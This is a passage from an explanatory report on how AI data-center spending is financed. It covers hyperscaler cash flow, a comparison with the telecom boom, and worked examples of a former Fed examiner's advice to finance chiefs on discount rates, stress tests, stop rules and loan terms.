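The assumption about capital spending matters more than the one about growth in operating cash flow. If capital spending levels off, operating cash flow has to rise by only 11% a year for the companies to break even in 2029. But if spending grows by 20% a year after 2027, free cash flow will still be negative in 2029 even with 30% growth in operating cash flow. Spending rose by 87% in 2026, and Amazon and Alphabet both plan large increases for 2027.

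The two assumptions also tend to conflict. Hyperscalers whose AI revenue is growing quickly will want to build more, and those that stop building may have done so because customers spent less than expected. Free cash flow would recover in either case. Positive free cash flow in 2029 would reassure lenders, but it wouldn't prove that the data centers had earned their cost of capital.

### What Slok thinks a slower payoff would do

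In July 2026, analysts expected the hyperscalers' free cash flow to more than double over the following years. Slok wrote that if it didn't, earnings would disappoint, because revenue would come late while depreciation and promised spending stayed on schedule. Shares in the Magnificent Seven would fall, and the rest of the market would fall too because those companies make up so much of it. The hyperscalers would borrow more, and rating agencies might downgrade them. He thought the result could be a recession.

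Some of this happened within months, but the cause was higher spending rather than delayed revenue. Free cash flow turned negative, tech shares fell and S&P lowered its outlook for Meta, even though cloud revenue was growing at its fastest pace in years. A delay in revenue would add to the strain.

A recession is the least certain step. A fall in AI investment would directly reduce GDP growth, but by less than Slok's figures imply, because much of the equipment is imported. He also gave no probability for the slower payoff. A chart he published that month, labeled an illustrative scenario and reproduced by The Decoder, shows actual earnings lagging expectations until 2029.

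### The telecom boom of the 1990s

In its report on AI investment, JPMorgan said its biggest fear was a repeat of the telecom industry's experience, according to 3DTested. Internet traffic grew too slowly to save many of the companies that had borrowed to lay fiber-optic cable, and WorldCom and Global Crossing went bankrupt in 2002. Equipment makers such as Lucent had lent customers money to buy their equipment, another form of circular financing.

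S&P Global (2026) found that capital spending relative to depreciation in the AI boom has passed its dot-com peak, but concluded that the AI boom had not yet developed the kind of financing that made the dot-com boom fragile. The hyperscalers have large profits from other businesses, which most of the new telecom companies of the dot-com era lacked. S&P Global saw the main danger in a shift from cash to debt before the investments had proved worthwhile, and that shift was well under way by the fall of 2026.

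Demand is different too. Much of the new cable lay unused from the start, while computing was scarce in 2026. But some computing customers depended on investors' money, as many internet companies did in 1999.

Waiting for customers costs far more with chips than with cable because chips have a shorter life. Suppose a company spends $75 billion on cable that lasts 25 years, and investors require a 6.15% annual return. It needs about $6 billion a year to recover the cost and provide that return, or about $7 billion if the cable sits idle for the first two years. Larkfield needs $17.9 billion a year from $75 billion of chips that last five years. If the chips sit idle for the first two years, it needs $31.7 billion in each of the remaining three.

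## A former Fed examiner's advice to finance chiefs on AI spending

Whether data centers fill up depends partly on chief financial officers (CFOs), who control how much their companies spend on AI. Mark Williams, who teaches finance at Boston University, advised them twice in Sheryl Estrada's Fortune column in November 2026. On November 4, the day after the midterm elections, Estrada (2026), in *The midterms won't ease borrowing costs. Here's what CFOs should do now*, quoted him and two other experts. On November 10, she interviewed him before an audience of CFOs at a New York dinner sponsored by the consulting firm Deloitte, and she published his remarks two days later (Estrada (2026), in *CFOs face a tough choice on AI spending as borrowing costs rise*).

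Williams spoke mainly to companies that buy AI. If they cut their budgets, developers earn less, and so do the hyperscalers that rent computers to developers.

Mark Williams has taught at Boston University since 2002, according to his official biography there. Before that he was a bank examiner for the Federal Reserve, a senior trading floor executive and a bank trust officer. His advice is therefore the judgment of an experienced risk manager. He cites no data on what AI projects earn, and none of the publications on his university's list cover AI.

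### Assume that capital will cost more

Estrada asked Williams what finance chiefs should do before the end of the year. Williams said they should assume their cost of capital was going up. A company can do this by discounting a project's future returns at a higher rate.

Suppose a freight company plans to spend $10 million on an AI system that fills in customs forms. After paying for tokens, it expects to save $2.6 million a year for five years. At a cost of capital of 8%, the first year's saving is worth $2.41 million today and the fifth year's is worth $1.77 million. All five are worth $10.38 million, so the project's net present value is about $0.38 million. At 10%, the savings are worth $9.86 million, and the net present value is −$0.14 million. The project is worth doing only if the company's capital costs less than about 9.4%.

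Two leaders of EY-Parthenon, an EY consulting business, gave Estrada similar advice on November 4. Josh Putnam told finance chiefs to expect high borrowing costs to last into 2027 and to move money out of investments that can't earn their cost of capital. Gregory Daco, the firm's chief economist, recommended testing each investment against a range of financing costs. He also suggested raising the hurdle rate, the lowest expected return at which a company approves a project.

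A finance chief can overdo this if persistent inflation is what keeps borrowing costs high, as Williams expected. Inflation also raises wages, so a system that replaces paid work saves more. If the freight company's savings grew by 2% a year after the first year, the project would be worth about +$0.22 million even at 10%. Savings don't grow this way if borrowing costs rise for another reason, such as lenders becoming more nervous.

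Higher rates also matter much less to companies that pay for AI as they use it. The accounting firm pays $20,000 for its tool and gets the benefit in the same year, so it has almost nothing to discount. Even if a company borrowed the entire $35,000 median budget in the survey by Baslandze and colleagues, a two-percentage-point rise in its interest rate would cost only $700 a year. Rising rates are more likely to stop large projects with upfront costs, or start-ups that depend on investors' money, than ordinary subscriptions.

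### Test several problems at once

Williams recommended conservative assumptions and scenarios that change more than one variable. The table applies this to the freight company's project.

| Scenario | Cost of capital | Net present value |
|---|---|---|
| As planned | 8% | +$0.38 million |
| Capital costs more | 10% | −$0.14 million |
| Every saving comes a year late | 8% | −$0.39 million |
| The project costs 10% more | 8% | −$0.62 million |
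| All three | 10% | −$2.04 million |

A one-year delay hurts this project more than a two-point rise in the cost of capital. A finance chief who worries only about interest rates may miss the larger risk that employees will take longer than expected to learn the system.

SpendHound, a spend-management company, surveyed 172 finance and procurement executives and found that 46% had exceeded their AI budgets in 2025 (Bacudo (2026), in *Finance leaders wary of fair AI pricing, survey finds*). But 37% had also exceeded their budgets for traditional finance and accounting software, so AI is only somewhat harder to budget for.

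Williams also advised companies to plan for stricter loan covenants, the conditions a borrower must meet. Say the freight company earns EBITDA of $12 million a year and owes $24 million, and its lender limits debt to three times EBITDA. Borrowing $10 million for the AI system raises the ratio to 2.8, within the limit. If the savings then come a year late and a weak economy cuts EBITDA by 10%, the ratio reaches 3.1. The lender could demand early repayment or a higher rate, even though the company has never missed a payment.

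A weak economy would affect the company's customers too, so Williams suggested stress-testing accounts receivable, the money customers owe for past sales. The freight company can list its unpaid invoices by customer and age, then estimate the effect of slower payment. With sales of $120 million a year, it would need about $4.9 million of extra cash if customers took 60 days to pay instead of 45. That is nearly two years of savings from the AI system. Williams also warned government contractors that a federal shutdown could delay their payments.

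Cloud companies could run the same test on their own customers. The most important case would be one in which OpenAI or Anthropic couldn't pay.

### Decide in advance when to stop

Williams wanted every AI project to have explicit measures of success or failure. Before starting, the freight company could record what it spends on customs forms, set a savings target and a deadline, and name the person who will decide whether to continue. If it waits for the results before choosing a measure, the project's managers can pick whichever one looks best.

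When deciding whether to stop, the company should compare the expected savings with the money it has yet to spend. Suppose it has spent $6 million of the $10 million when it learns that the finished system will save only $1.5 million a year. At 8%, those savings are worth about $6 million, so the company should never have started. But finishing costs only another $4 million, so it should finish. It should stop only if it expects to save less than about $1 million a year. The same reasoning can lead a hyperscaler to finish a half-built data center that it would no longer start.

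A company also needs to be able to stop AI spending quickly. Deloitte's *North American CFOs cite AI cost-governance gaps in third-quarter 2026 survey* (2026) found that most organizations would need several business days or longer to pause AI use if costs passed approved limits. Axios' *OpenAI's CFO pitches a new way to measure AI's value* (2026) reported an extreme case in which a company accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Anthropic's Claude in one month. At that pace, a five-day delay would cost more than $80 million. An automatic spending cap would be safer than a rule that somebody has to enforce.

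Williams told finance chiefs to work closely with their chief risk officers. Risk officers look for dangers across the whole company, so they can notice that several departments depend on the same AI supplier or that every project is planned around the same fall in token prices. They can also question a forecast without having a stake in the project.

This advice fits Williams's account of why the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in 2008, which he published a book about in 2010. In BU Today's *Learning from Lehman Brothers*, he blamed excessive risk-taking, boards that lacked independence and weak oversight by regulators. But the comparison suits indebted AI builders better than their customers, because Lehman had borrowed heavily to buy financial assets, while most companies that subscribe to an AI service risk little more than the subscription.

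### Measure the cost of finished work

Williams told companies to connect project spending to financial results. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, had proposed a more detailed way to do this in July, in *A scorecard for the AI age* (OpenAI, 2026). Her measure, "useful intelligence per dollar," consists of four questions: whether AI completes work that matters, what each successful task costs, how dependable the results are, and whether each dollar buys more work as use grows.

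To find the cost of a successful task, a company adds up everything it spends on the work, including employees' time, checking and repeated attempts, and divides the total by the number of results that were good enough. Friar also suggests counting how many results were ready to use, how many needed correction and how many a person had to finish.

Suppose the accounting firm tests two AI models on 100 drafts each. The cheap model costs $5 a draft, and 30 of its drafts need correcting. The expensive one costs $20 a draft, and 10 need correcting. An employee's time costs $60 an hour.

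| | Cheap model | Expensive model |
|---|---|---|
| Model's price for 100 drafts | $500 | $2,000 |
| Cost per good draft if a correction takes one hour | $23 | $26 |
| Cost per good draft if a correction takes two hours | $41 | $32 |

The expensive model is the better choice if a correction takes more than 75 minutes. Friar is right that a low token price can be misleading, but the firm has to measure how long its own corrections take to know which model to buy.

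Friar has an interest in the outcome because OpenAI sells some of the most expensive models, and her post also promotes the company's products. Axios reports that executives already compare costs this way but often reach a different conclusion, sending everyday tasks to the cheapest model that can do them and saving the most capable models for the hardest work. This reduces customers' bills and developers' revenue.

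A falling cost per task may also fail to raise profits. When the accounting firm kept all five employees, the staff time for a set of accounts, plus a share of the AI bill, cost about $544 instead of $600. But the firm still paid for the hours it couldn't sell, so its total pay and AI bill came to $611 for each of the 1,040 sets it sold. A finance chief following Williams's advice should use the $611, because that is what the firm actually spent per set.

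### Shorter and longer loans

Williams's advice on borrowing seems inconsistent. On November 4, he told companies that rely on commercial paper, which is very short-term corporate debt, to consider longer-term funding. He feared that political deadlock would push up short-term rates sharply and make banks less willing to lend, so he also suggested arranging credit lines with several banks. In the November 12 column, he suggested considering shorter-term financing for AI projects rather than automatically borrowing for the long term.

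Both pieces of advice make sense if a loan should last about as long as the asset it pays for. This is an interpretation, since Estrada does not quote Williams giving that reason.

If the freight company paid for its five-year system with 90-day commercial paper, it would have to replace the debt about 20 times. If investors refused to buy more after nine months, it would have to repay $10 million before it had received a full year's savings. A 20-year bond would avoid that risk, but the company could still be paying interest 15 years after the system was obsolete. A five-year loan at 8%, repaid in equal yearly installments, would cost $2.5 million a year, which the savings would just cover.

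Another possible reason to borrow short-term is to refinance when rates fall, but this fits poorly with Williams's other advice, that finance chiefs should assume capital will cost more. If he is right, the freight company should also fix its interest rate for the full five years.

By this rule, Meta's 20-year notes suit its buildings better than its AI chips. But long-term debt protects Meta from having to refinance during an AI slump.

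### Whether companies will spend less on AI

"I think it's going to be reduced," Williams said of AI spending, because harder financing would make companies examine investments more closely. Estrada reports no figure or date for the reduction. Williams also warned that companies that did nothing would lose their competitive edge. Estrada concludes that Williams expects finance chiefs to choose their projects more carefully rather than retreat from AI.

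Cutting back on AI spending can be a mistake even when AI hasn't raised profits. After rivals forced the accounting firm's prices down, it earned $89,000, less than before it bought its AI tool. Without the tool, it would have lost $11,000, so the tool was worth $100,000 a year.

The freight company can include this effect in its calculation. At a 10% cost of capital, its project falls short by only about $38,000 a year. If refusing the project would drive customers to faster rivals and reduce yearly profit by more than that, the company should go ahead. But a manager can defend almost any project by claiming that rivals are doing the same, so the finance chief should ask for evidence that customers would leave.

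Surveys provide little evidence that companies in general will cut AI spending. The bank Capital One polled 1,000 financial decision-makers at American companies with yearly revenue of $20 million to $2 billion (Bacudo (2026), *US middle market firms boost AI investment, survey finds*). About 72% planned to invest in AI over the next 12 months, up from 66% in the previous survey, and the share investing $10 million or more rose from 24% to 30%. These sums are far larger than the $35,000 that Baslandze and colleagues found at the median company. Capital One's sample probably includes many larger companies, and its respondents may count more kinds of spending as AI investment. The increase is still evidence against Williams's forecast, although respondents may change their plans if borrowing costs keep rising.

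PYMNTS's *Companies Put Investment Returns Ahead of Demand in Spending Plans* (2026) offers some support for the other part of his argument, that companies will examine spending more closely. It found that returns on past investments had become more important than a recovery in customer demand in prompting companies to spend. Companies that judge AI projects by their returns could cancel weak ones and still spend more overall.

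Williams expected the pressure to be uneven among AI companies too, hurting lower-rated borrowers more than highly rated tech companies. Lenders were already drawing that distinction, as the gap between Oracle's and Microsoft's coupons shows. He thought the midterm results would add to data center developers' problems. Candidates who campaigned on rising electricity bills had won important races, and at least 14 towns in Ohio had restricted data centers. He expected this uncertainty to raise developers' costs and lead private lenders to ask for higher interest rates. Daco warned of a backlash if AI raised households' power bills while only a few people benefited.

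Hyperscalers are counting on such fast growth that they could be in trouble even if companies never reduce their AI budgets. Estrada reports that 42% of finance chiefs in the Bain survey expected to increase AI budgets by more than 30% over the next two years. Even if revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic grew by 30% every year, it would reach less than a sixth of the $3 trillion a year that the planned data centers might need from final users by 2031.
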